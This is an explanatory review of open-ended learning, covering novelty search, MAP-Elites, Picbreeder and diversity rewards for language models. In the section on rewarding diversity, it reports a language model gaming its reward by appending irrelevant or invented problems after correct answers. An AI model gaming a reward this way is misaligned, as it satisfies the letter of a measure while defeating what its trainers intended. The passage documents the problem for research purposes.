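# Who decides what counts as interesting in open-ended learning systems

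## Why an open-ended system needs a judge of what is interesting

Open-ended learning is a branch of machine learning about systems that keep producing new things to learn, with no fixed end point. These may be tasks, skills, game strategies, pictures or research ideas. The term spread quickly and is used loosely. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used it in 2022 and complained that very few try to define it.

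In most machine learning, a person picks the problem before training begins. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program called an agent observes its surroundings and acts on them. It receives a reward, a number that scores its actions, and training adjusts the agent to increase that reward. To train an agent to play chess, a programmer writes a reward for winning. An open-ended system has no single task. It trains on a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that it extends as it goes, so something has to decide which task comes next.

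### Choosing among too many tasks

An open-ended system has endless tasks to choose from, but most are useless for training, many because they cannot be solved. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) studied agents in a small grid world of rooms, doors, keys and balls, where a program drew instructions and room layouts at random and independently of each other. The instruction was often impossible in the layout it was paired with, such as opening a red door in a level with no doors. Agents trained on these random pairs solved almost nothing, while agents whose curriculum favoured solvable but demanding pairs did far better.

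An agent learns little from tasks it always fails or has already mastered. Researchers usually identify such tasks by the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to language models that train on mathematics questions. Several common training methods compare each attempt with the model's average on that question and reinforce the attempts that beat it. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing. Foster and colleagues therefore scored questions by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This score, which they call learnability, is zero at both extremes and peaks at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time. Training on the highest-scoring questions reached the best accuracy of ordinary training in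 roughly a third to two-thirds of the steps. In one experiment, as the model approached 95% accuracy on its grade-school training problems, the researchers had to double the pool of candidates to keep finding enough high-scoring questions.

Some systems store promising tasks in an archive and compare new tasks against them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an agent trained with a fixed-size archive. A new task that scored high enough replaced the lowest-scoring one. The paper calls the selected tasks "interesting", in quotation marks, meaning that they are at the edge of what the agent can do.

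*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that removing every impossible or mastered task still leaves countless tasks that are learnable but pointless. An agent could go on forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. The paper proposes consulting a foundation model, a large model trained on broad human-made data such as internet text, because people constantly write about what they find interesting or dull. Foster and colleagues concede a similar gap in their measure. A model asked to guess the result of a coin flip will be right about half the time, so the question scores as highly learnable although it has nothing to teach. The score doesn't measure whether any question is worth learning. A system's interestingness criterion is the rule it uses to decide which task or product to pursue, keep or reward.

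### Novelty and learnability

The definition of open-endedness that recent papers most often adopt, restate or attack comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by a group at Google DeepMind. In this definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be anything from aircraft designs to successive versions of a game-playing program. After seeing the artifacts up to time $t$, an observer uses its model of the sequence to predict the artifact at a later time $T$. A loss function $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong that prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ below averages the loss over chance.

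The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Novelty means

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Suppose the observer stops learning at time $t$. Whichever later artifact one picks, a still less predictable one follows at some point. Learnability holds the artifact fixed and varies how much the observer has seen beforehand:

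$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A longer history gives a better prediction. (This is a broader notion than the success-rate formula of Foster and colleagues, since it concerns an onlooker's predictions and not a learner's score on one question.)

Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics would have trouble predicting Maxwell's equations, more trouble with quantum mechanics, and still more with present-day particle physics, so the line of work is novel. It is also learnable, because reading the earlier papers helps the student anticipate the later ones. Taken literally, the learnability condition is severe, since every additional artifact has to improve the prediction of everything after it. They suggest a looser version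 that tolerates a small probability of exceptions.

Sigaud and colleagues had earlier required only that, at any time, the system will eventually produce something the observer considers new. They noticed that some trivial systems meet this requirement. A program that sets itself the goal of counting to ever larger numbers is open-ended for a naive observer. Under the 2024 definition, it stops being open-ended once the observer understands the rule, because every later number is then perfectly predictable. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses the 2024 definition almost unchanged.

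### The noisy television

A standard test case for any such definition is a television that shows random noise. Pure static is not open-ended because it stops being novel. Once the observer has learned that every pattern of dots is equally likely, no future frame is harder to predict than any other, on average. If someone instead keeps switching to an arbitrary new channel, the television is still not open-ended. Each switch may surprise the observer, so novelty remains, but the sequence is not learnable because the channels already seen carry no information about the next one.

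The example comes from research on curiosity, where it describes a real engineering fault. One way to make an agent explore is to reward it for prediction error, so that it seeks out what it cannot yet predict. But random events never become predictable, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for observing them. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the idea and the discovery of this weakness to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. An early remedy was to reward only errors that shrink over time, an approach now known as learning progress.

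Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) turned the thought experiment into a real one in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and earned a reward only on reaching the farthest room. It never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to get there every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after long training. One of the two versions they tested computed prediction error only over features of the scene that reveal which action the agent took. That ought to screen out ordinary static, which the agent cannot influence, but it does not screen out channel changes, because the agent causes them.

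The two conditions avoid a problem that a cruder criterion has, but they do less to exclude information that is learnable and of no use to anyone. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) warns that an agent that gathers all the information it can may spend its lifetime on irrelevant facts. The paper borrows a comparison from 1966: if losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information.

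### Interestingness as a choice of loss function

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that keeps designing aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs both surprising and instructive. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which might find every design new but could never grasp the principles behind any of them. Nor is it open-ended for a superintelligent alien with vast aerospace knowledge, who understands them all but may not be surprised by any.

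Memory matters as well as knowledge. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually start forgetting the early ones, and a reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will get little from the article on the chain rule. Computing power matters too. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from data, separately from how random the data look. Animal photographs score high on structure, while the same photographs with their pixels shuffled have almost none. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks like noise to any observer with realistic resources, but anyone with the secret key can reproduce it exactly. Finzi and colleagues stress that the measure doesn't take into account whether the structure helps with any particular task.

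Observers can also differ in what they care to predict, not only in what they can predict. The 2024 paper's definition doesn't mention interestingness, but the paper says that it enters through the observer's choice of loss function. The interesting parts of an artifact are the features that the observer has decided are useful to learn about. In the paper's example, a research student ignores a paper's font and attends to its method. A historian of typography could read the same stack of papers with the opposite priorities, and might find nothing new in the work of a laboratory that kept producing surprising physics but never changed its typeface. The two readers reach different verdicts on the same papers because they count different prediction errors.

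The paper's one restriction on this freedom is that the observer must fix the loss function in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard what the system produced, invent more agreeable artifacts, and call the system open-ended because of them. The paper argues that once the observer is fixed, open-endedness is objective and can be tested by experiment. It adds that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if being reasonable means predicting in a way that approaches Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones. That seems too hopeful, because two ideal predictors could agree on every probability and still disagree about which errors matter.

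The definition therefore leaves open who the observer is, and its two inequalities give no reason to choose the student over the mouse. The paper calls this choice a free parameter of great importance, and it gives people priority for reasons outside the mathematics. The goal is to produce artifacts that are valuable to individuals and to society, and a human observer also narrows an otherwise unmanageable search. Safety is another reason, because a superhuman system with a larger memory might go on judging itself open-ended long after people had lost the ability to follow it. The paper still deliberately allows other observers, partly so that the definition covers biological evolution, which had no human observers for most of its history.

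Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to the observer-based definition because, they argue, an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. Their own definition is based on reward. For a given level of expected reward $\rho$, it measures the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that achieves $\rho$. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this required information growing, on average, in proportion to time. A choice among $n$ fixed options does not qualify, because identifying one option takes at most $\log n$ units of information, so the required information cannot keep growing. This definition captures improvement, which the observer-based one does not, but it replaces the observer with a reward function that somebody has to write.

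### Who sets the criterion, who applies it and who can change it

Even if people should be the observers, there is still the question of how their judgment reaches a running program. In any open-ended system, different parties may set the criterion, apply it during the run, and have the power to change it. In the television experiment, Burda and colleagues set the criterion by making prediction error a source of reward and choosing the features on which to compute it. Software applied it at every step without consulting them. To change it, they would have had to edit the program and train again.

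Discussions of autonomy tend to conflate who generates an agent's goals with who decides which goals are interesting. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish agents whose goals come from the environment, agents that generate their own goals, and "teachable" agents, whose goal-setting others can influence. Even an agent that invents all its own goals may rank them by a formula that a programmer wrote before the run began.

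A stand-in usually applies the criterion, since no person can inspect every candidate task in a long training run. Hughes and colleagues call this stand-in a proxy observer, a component inside the system that steers it towards things the true observer outside would find novel and learnable. Simple error measures used to fill this role, and foundation models now can. Researchers have often not tested how well a proxy matches the people it stands for. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), existing exploring agents either define interestingness relative to themselves or take it from a foundation model, without a comparison against what people select.

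Change in what an observer cares about is the hardest of the three to fit into the formal definition. The definition requires a loss function that is fixed before the observer knows anything about the system, but people often find out what they care about by looking at results. Under the definition, someone who watches a run for a month and comes to want something else from it has become a different observer. The system can adjust to that person's new interests only if its builders left a way for them to change its internal proxy for what is interesting.

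## Novelty search and MAP-Elites: the designer defines what counts as different

A proxy observer can be as simple as a formula for distance. In evolutionary computation, a program copies candidate solutions with random changes, tests them, and breeds from those that score best. The score usually comes from a fitness function, which measures how close a candidate comes to a goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal and scores each candidate by how much it differs from earlier ones. The designer no longer sets a goal but still has to define what counts as different.

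Lehman and Stanley dropped the goal because apparent progress towards it can be misleading. To escape a Chinese finger trap, for example, you first have to push your fingers together, and a score that rewards pulling them apart would penalise that step. They call problems like this deceptive.

### How novelty search works

The designer first decides how to summarise a candidate's behaviour as a list of numbers, which researchers call a behaviour descriptor. For a robot in a maze, the list might hold the two coordinates of the place where it stops. The program then runs each candidate, records its descriptor, and compares it with the current population and with an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. The novelty score $\rho(x)$ of a candidate $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$:

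$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

A candidate that behaves like many others has close neighbours and gets a low score. Candidates that score above a set threshold enter the archive, and the highest scorers produce the next generation. Because the archive records past behaviour, candidates that repeat it tend to score low. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop.

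When a two-legged robot is learning to walk, a conventional score might reward it for falling as far forward as possible, which probably won't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling. Once the archive contains the easy falls, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. In Lehman and Stanley's walking experiment, the robots evolved for novelty walked significantly farther than those evolved for distance.

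### The deceptive maze

Their best-known test used simulated robots in mazes with dead ends that pass close to the goal. Each robot had six range sensors for detecting walls, four sensors that showed the direction of the goal, and a small neural network that turned the readings into movement. Evolution altered the networks. In one condition, a robot scored higher the nearer it finished to the goal. In another, it was scored for novelty, with its final position as the descriptor. A control condition selected robots at random. The evolutionary algorithm was otherwise the same, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

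In the harder of two mazes, a robot had to move well away from the goal before approaching it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. Selection by the goal-based score succeeded in three runs, and random selection succeeded in four. In the easier maze, novelty search and goal-based selection always succeeded, but goal-based selection needed about three times as many evaluations.

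The novelty score contained no information about where the goal was, but the choice of descriptor did reflect the goal. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position and ignored its route because the task was to reach a particular place. When they used the robot's distance from the goal instead, so that all places equally far from the goal counted as the same, the success rate fell to 11 runs in 40. Making the descriptor coarser did much less harm. When they divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all final positions within a square as identical, the search still worked, but about three times more slowly. Recording 200 positions along the route made no significant difference. The amount of detail seems to have mattered less than whether the descriptor distinguished the places a robot had to discover on its way to the goal.

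### MAP-Elites keeps the best of each kind

Novelty search keeps unusual candidates no matter how badly they perform. Quality-diversity algorithms search for many different solutions, each of which performs well compared with similar ones. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, which became a standard quality-diversity algorithm.

The user chooses a performance measure and a few features, then divides the range of each feature into intervals to make a grid. For robots, one cell might hold tall, light designs and another short, heavy ones. The program starts by placing some random designs in the grid. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the design there, and measures the copy's features and performance. The features determine which cell the copy belongs to. If that cell is empty, the copy takes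 it. Otherwise the better of the two designs stays, so a heavy robot competes only with robots of similar height and weight.

One of Mouret and Clune's experiments shows why a designer might want this. Earlier work had evolved simulated soft-bodied robots from blocks of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff material resembling bone, but the robots that evolved rarely included the bone. Rewarding bone directly might have produced robots with too much of it, and nobody knew how much was right. Mouret and Clune made the percentage of bone one axis of a 128-by-128 grid and body size the other, and measured performance by the distance travelled in ten seconds. In one part of the map, the designs changed gradually from a fast, flexible robot resembling a rabbit to a slow one resembling a turtle with a heavy shell.

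MAP-Elites found good designs across far more of the grid than two conventional evolutionary algorithms did, although its best robot was not significantly faster than theirs. Each method had five to eight finished runs, and Mouret and Clune describe their data as preliminary.

### The same four robots under two descriptors

The choice of features determines which candidates count as novel. Suppose four robots each walk for ten seconds. A designer could describe them by how far they travel or by the fraction of time they have a foot on the ground. Each robot's novelty here is its mean distance, on the chosen feature, from the two robots most similar to it.

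| Robot | Distance travelled (m) | Novelty by distance | Ground contact (%) | Novelty by contact | Energy used (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | 85 | 12.5 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 20 | 52.5 | 50 |
| C | 4 | 2.5 | 70 | 10.0 | 20 |
| D | 9 | 6.0 | 75 | 7.5 | 40 |

By distance, robot B's nearest neighbours are A and C, 1 and 2 metres away, so B scores 1.5. By ground contact, its nearest neighbours are C and D, 50 and 55 percentage points away, so it scores 52.5. Ranked from most to least novel, the robots are D, C, A, B by distance and the reverse, B, A, C, D, by ground contact. Robot B hops, but a descriptor that records only distance makes it look like the least original of the four.

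In MAP-Elites, too, the designer's choice of features affects which robots the program keeps. Suppose that using less energy counts as better performance, and that each feature is divided into two cells. If the cells are "under 5 metres" and "5 metres or more", the program keeps C, which uses less energy than A and B, and D, which has a cell to itself. If the cells are "under 50% contact" and "50% or more", it keeps B and C. B, the hopping robot, uses the most energy of all, so the program keeps it only if the designer thought of measuring ground contact.

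*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) describes two ways engineers have defined behaviour for the same six-legged robot. To help the robot recover quickly from damage, they describe each behaviour by the share of time each leg touches the ground, which yields an archive of different fast gaits. To help it navigate, they describe each behaviour by where the robot ends up. In the paper's simulations, an archive based on final position contained fewer ways of using the legs than archives based on descriptors the program had learned.

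### Endless trivial differences

A descriptor that works in one setting can fail in another. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into unlimited empty space. Every new stopping place there counted as novel, though reaching it required no skill at getting around walls. With the same descriptor that had succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, novelty search now solved the maze in only 5 of 100. The goal-based score did no better, with 2 of 100. The walls of the closed maze had helped make novelty useful, because a robot could reach new places only by learning to get past them. In the open maze, the search could keep finding new stopping places without learning to navigate, much as the agent in *OMNI* could rearrange silverware forever.

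A fixed grid prevents this endless wandering because MAP-Elites has a finite number of cells to fill. But it also rules out any kind of novelty the designer did not foresee. Mouret and Clune concede that their algorithm cannot be open-ended for this reason. They note that nature creates new niches as it fills old ones, as when beavers build dams and change the environment for other species.

### Learning the descriptor from data

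Choosing features by hand is so consequential that a program might learn them instead. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) tested AURORA, an algorithm that learns features from a robot's raw sensor data. It uses an encoder, typically a neural network, to compress the data into a few numbers from which a second network can approximately rebuild the original. These numbers serve as the behaviour descriptor. AURORA repeatedly collects behaviours, retrains the encoder on the whole archive, and recomputes all the descriptors. It retrains less often as the archive stabilises.

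In tests on a wheeled robot in a maze, a six-legged walker and a robotic arm that pushes an air-hockey puck, AURORA performed about as well as algorithms with hand-written descriptors, and its archives were diverse in more respects. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also reports a very small loss in performance compared with MAP-Elites.

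AURORA's descriptors come from sensor data alone rather than from human judgments, but people still make many of the choices, starting with the sensor. The walker's data came from a single overhead picture at the end of each trial, so two robots that took different routes to the same final pose would look identical. The air-hockey data recorded the puck's whole path, so it could distinguish different routes to the same spot. Designers also choose the compression method, which tends to preserve whatever helps to rebuild the data, whether or not anyone cares about it. They write the performance measure and set a target size for the archive, and the program stays near that size by adjusting how different a newcomer must be. In all three tasks, the sensor data contained everything needed to work out the hand-written descriptor, so the experiments did not test what happens when designers record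 the wrong thing.

AURORA also fills part of its archive with behaviours that are irrelevant to any given task. Grillotti and Cully (2022) addressed this by giving the program a task. Every ten iterations, it attempts the task and records which behaviours were useful. It then stretches distances around those behaviours, so that similar new ones count as more novel and enter the archive more easily. The robot reached its navigation targets in fewer moves than with AURORA, but the archive lost some of its overall variety, and the hand-written descriptor, final position, still gave the best results. The designers chose the task instead of naming the features that mattered.

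### Rewarding diversity in language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied quality-diversity to the post-training of language models, the stage in which developers use rewards to improve a model's answers. Post-training often makes those answers more alike. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked a model trained only for quality to recommend a city, and it recommended Tokyo in 97 of 100 answers.

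To remedy this, Chen and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, usually four, and rewarded the group for diversity as well as quality. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together, so the embedding served as the behaviour descriptor. The diversity reward measured the volume that the vectors span, which shrinks towards zero as the answers become more alike. When they instead rewarded the average distance between pairs of answers, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 recommendations, because two clusters far apart are enough to give a high average. With the volume formula, the model's recommendations covered 11 cities.

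On grade-school mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues at first judged quality only by whether the final answer was correct. The model learned to game the reward by solving the problem and then adding irrelevant text, which made its answers look more diverse without lowering their quality score. After correctly working out that a girl called Gretchen had 110 coins, for example, it went on to an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The space after the answer was like the open ground outside the maze, because anything the model put there could count as different and the correctness check did not cover it.

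Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the answer and the question, so that irrelevant text would receive a smaller reward. The model began adding superficially related text instead. In one case, it correctly added up a man's lunch breaks and then invented a second problem about his dog's diet. The model stopped gaming the reward when they replaced the correctness check with a reward model, a separate model that scores the quality of the whole response. Accuracy on a single attempt was then about the same with the diversity reward (76.3%) as without it (76.8%). The chance that at least one of ten attempts was correct rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, which suggests that some of the added variety was useful.

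*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) builds the safeguards into the reward from the start. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under instructions that assign it a numbered role from 1 to 6 and nothing more. Each response $i$ receives

$$r_i=\lambda_q\,q_i+\lambda_d\,g_i\,\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-e_i\cdot e_j}{2}+\text{penalties},$$

where $q_i$ is a quality reward, $e_i$ is the response's embedding, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The minimum is the distance to the most similar of the other five responses. This is Lehman and Stanley's score with $k=1$, except that the comparison covers only the current group and there is no archive. The gate $g_i$ equals 1 if a reward model scores the response above a threshold and 0 if not, so a poor response earns nothing for being unusual. The threshold depends on how well the original model handled the same prompt.

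Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, more than twice as many as the original. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. A version trained on the diversity reward alone gave the most varied answers of all, but its accuracy collapsed whenever it answered in one of the numbered roles. Even with the gate, the researchers needed the penalties for excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting. Without the language penalty, some models mixed languages, which made their answers seem diverse, and quality fell. The method also did little for one of the tasks closest to research, proposing titles and abstracts for future scientific papers. Diversity barely increased on that task, and the quality score fell from 4.25 to 3.96.

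One of the paper's example prompts is a request for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model named six different books, four of them with "night" in the title, including a Michael Connelly crime novel that fits the request less well. Someone looking for reading suggestions might prefer the varied list, but someone who wanted the most obvious answer would not. Users can choose, since omitting the role numbers gives them a single ordinary answer.

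## Picbreeder and human feedback: people choose directly

A designer can show people the candidates and let them pick, instead of writing a formula for what counts as different. Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, did this with pictures. Visitors chose the images they liked, a program bred new ones from them, and anyone could continue from an image that someone else had published. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe the site's first three years, when visitors published more than 7,500 images.

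### How visitors bred pictures

A small neural network draws each picture. For every point, it takes in the coordinates and the distance from the centre and outputs a colour. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine wave, which repeats, or a bell curve, which is symmetrical. The first networks have only a few nodes. An algorithm called NEAT randomly changes their connections and occasionally adds a new node or connection, so the pictures can become more elaborate over generations.

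A visitor saw 15 images at a time and selected one or more as parents. The program altered copies of the parents' networks to produce the next 15. When satisfied, the visitor published an image. Other people could "branch" from it by breeding from a copy, while the original stayed in the archive.

Branching helped Picbreeder avoid two problems that had held back earlier systems of this kind. The first is that people tire of choosing after 10 to 20 generations, which is seldom enough to produce anything notable. Picbreeder's visitors could build on earlier visitors' sessions, so the average published image had about 151 generations behind it. The second problem is that people disagree. An earlier site, the Living Image Project, asked visitors to vote on which images should breed, and 8,346 votes over 14 months produced only 25 generations. Picbreeder's visitors didn't need to agree because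 each could take a picture in a different direction.

Visitors therefore decided which images were interesting, and each could use a different criterion. The designers still influenced which images people noticed, since the front page showed the top-rated, most branched and best new images alongside a random selection. Most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated, so a site that kept only top-rated images would have discarded many of their ancestors.

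### An alien face that became a car

Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, recounts in the workshop slides *The Picbreeder Experiment* how he found a picture of a car on the site by accident. He wanted more alien faces, so he branched from one that another visitor had evolved. As he bred it, the eyes moved down the picture and turned into wheels. He would never have picked the alien as a starting point for a car, and he would not have evolved the alien himself.

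Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace the ancestry of another well-known image, the Skull. The Skull took 74 generations to evolve, and its ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

### Automated search for the same pictures

Woolley and Stanley then tested whether a program could find such images when given them as targets. They chose six that Picbreeder users had evolved, ranging from a simple pattern to the Skull. They kept Picbreeder's encoding and breeding software but replaced the visitor's choices with a score for how closely each candidate matched the target, pixel by pixel. Each run bred 150 candidates per generation for up to 30,000 generations.

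| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Each failed run for the Skull went through about 4.5 million candidates, while the visitors who found it had looked at roughly 1,100 images along its line of descent. Even the successful runs produced clumsier networks. The networks that drew the Crescent averaged about 20 functions, compared with 7 in the original.

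Woolley and Stanley blame the use of resemblance as a guide. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so selecting images for their resemblance to one would eliminate those ancestors. A more accurate image comparison would make this worse, they argue, because it would give the ancestors even lower scores. Goal-based selection failed in Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze for the same reason.

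### The argument against objectives

Stanley and Joel Lehman built a general argument on results like these in their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. An ambitious goal lies many steps away from anything people can already make. The discoveries that lead to it, which Stanley and Lehman call stepping stones, often don't resemble it, and nobody knows in advance what they are. Anyone who measures progress by closeness to the goal will therefore discard some of them. But people can recognise that something is interesting without knowing where it will lead. If many people keep what interests them, each for different reasons, some of what they keep will be stepping stones that somebody else needs.

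In his slides, Stanley extends this to natural evolution, technology and culture. He concludes that achieving our highest goals requires a willingness to abandon them. He adds that it helps you if other people ignore the path you think is right, because they may find what you need for your own greatest discoveries.

### How much the famous cases prove

The automated search had to reproduce one particular image, while visitors could publish anything that turned out well. Researchers singled out the Skull after they already knew it was striking. Nobody has shown that visitors could produce a skull on request, and Woolley and Stanley say that even for a person, evolving it again from scratch is virtually impossible. They therefore propose judging a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can repeat a given one. That is a sensible standard for an open-ended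 system, but it doesn't help someone who needs one specific result.

It is also unclear how typical the car and the Skull are. Stanley writes in his slides that stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product" and shows more examples, including a teapot and a penguin, but he gives no count for the whole archive. Secretan and colleagues show some lineages in which the stepping stones do resemble the final product. A series of faces became steadily more detailed, and a visitor bred a new landscape from an existing one in only 14 generations. Even the Skull had some ancestors that hinted at it. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) report in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a face-like picture with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull.

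Visitors to Picbreeder sometimes had goals. Stanley wanted to breed alien faces, but he gave up that goal when he saw an image that looked like a car. His story is better evidence for being willing to change goals than for having none.

A fixed target can mislead a search, but the automated search failed partly because of its method. Kumar and colleagues reproduced the Skull exactly with gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections to reduce the error. The original discovery helped them, because they started with a layered version of the Skull's own network and randomised only the strengths of its connections. When they used the network's original, sparser layout, all three attempts got stuck. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, also note that searches aimed at known Picbreeder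 images have done better with quality-diversity methods.

### The encoding and the choosers

The way Picbreeder represents images partly explains its results. Its designers chose functions that produce symmetry and repetition, which are common in faces, animals and vehicles. Three of the site's most frequent tags were "Face", "Eye" and "Alien". But the encoding was not enough by itself. When Secretan and colleagues bred networks from randomly selected parents, for about as many generations as visitors did, the pictures had some structure but weren't recognisable.

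Earle and colleagues came closer to separating the two influences. They rebuilt Picbreeder with the same kind of networks and breeding, but replaced the visitors with a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. In their main experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the parents, published images and rated them over 2,000 sessions. The researchers repeated each experiment six times.

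Without added randomness or variety among the agents, the archives tended to contain dozens of slight variations on the same form, and the model kept branching from the same few pictures. Two lineages ended in similar cars, but the human one got there through a face, an eye and a frog, while the model's went through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Since the encoding was nearly the same, much of the difference probably came from who was choosing.

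Variety among the choosers seemed to help. Earle and colleagues wrote 1,000 personalities with the help of a language model and gave each session one at random. They had a model caption every image and measured how much the captions varied in meaning. This measure of variety rose from 0.696 to 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730. But 10 to 20% of the images were now noisy, mostly grey patterns that people could not interpret, and the captioning model described them in many different ways. The human archive still looked more varied and refined to the researchers.

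### What the evolved networks look like inside

Kumar and colleagues compared the Skull network that visitors had evolved with the one they had trained by gradient descent. Both networks draw the same picture. To see how each was organised, they changed one connection at a time and redrew the image. In the visitors' network, one connection controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They found similar results for a butterfly and an apple, and in the evolved apple network, one connection swung the stem from side to side.

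They attribute this to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared early in the Skull's ancestry, visitors kept it, and later features built on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished image and learned the two halves separately. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) also concludes that users somehow select for networks that vary in orderly ways.

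This strengthens one argument against objectives, which is that even when a search with a fixed target succeeds, the result may be harder to build on. The evidence is still limited, because Kumar and colleagues analysed only three images in depth and the two methods differ in more than whether they have a target. For example, NEAT grows its networks gradually, while gradient descent started with a full-sized one. Kumar and colleagues say that NEAT's importance is not well understood, but they suspect that the absence of a target matters more, because Woolley and Stanley's automated search, which had targets, also used NEAT and produced bloated networks. But that comparison rests on the three simplest targets, one of which the search reached only once.

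### Learning what people see as different

Picbreeder needs a person for every selection, so researchers have looked for ways to get more out of each human choice. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) proposes a hybrid in which people steer the search and influence which kind of search runs. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask people an easier question and train a model on the answers, so the search can continue without them.

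The question involves three items. A person looks at the first and says which of the other two is more like it. The program turns each item into a list of measurements and then compresses the list into a few numbers, $z$, which serve as its behaviour descriptor. Training adjusts the compression to agree with the answers. If the person said that item 2 is more like item 1 than item 3 is, the program reduces

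$$\max\bigl(0,\; m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the distance between two descriptors and $m$ is a safety margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and items 2 and 3 lie at distances 2 and 2.5 from item 1. The order is right, but the gap is only 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. It falls to zero once item 3 is at least 1 unit farther away than item 2.

MAP-Elites then uses the learned descriptor in place of a hand-written one. The first answers are about random, mostly poor items, which may differ from one another in other ways than good items do. The program therefore collects new answers as the search improves, in four rounds that end halfway through the run.

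Ding and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robotic arm and a robot in a maze. In both cases the true descriptor was a position, so a program answered the questions in place of people by measuring distances. With 1,000 answers, the arm search reached 77.3% of the cells in a grid of true positions over the whole run. A search with the hand-written descriptor reached 79.5%, and the best version of AURORA, which used no answers, reached 63.2%. In the maze, the method reached 51.3% with 200 answers, compared with 52.7% for the hand-written descriptor and 46.7% for the best version of AURORA.

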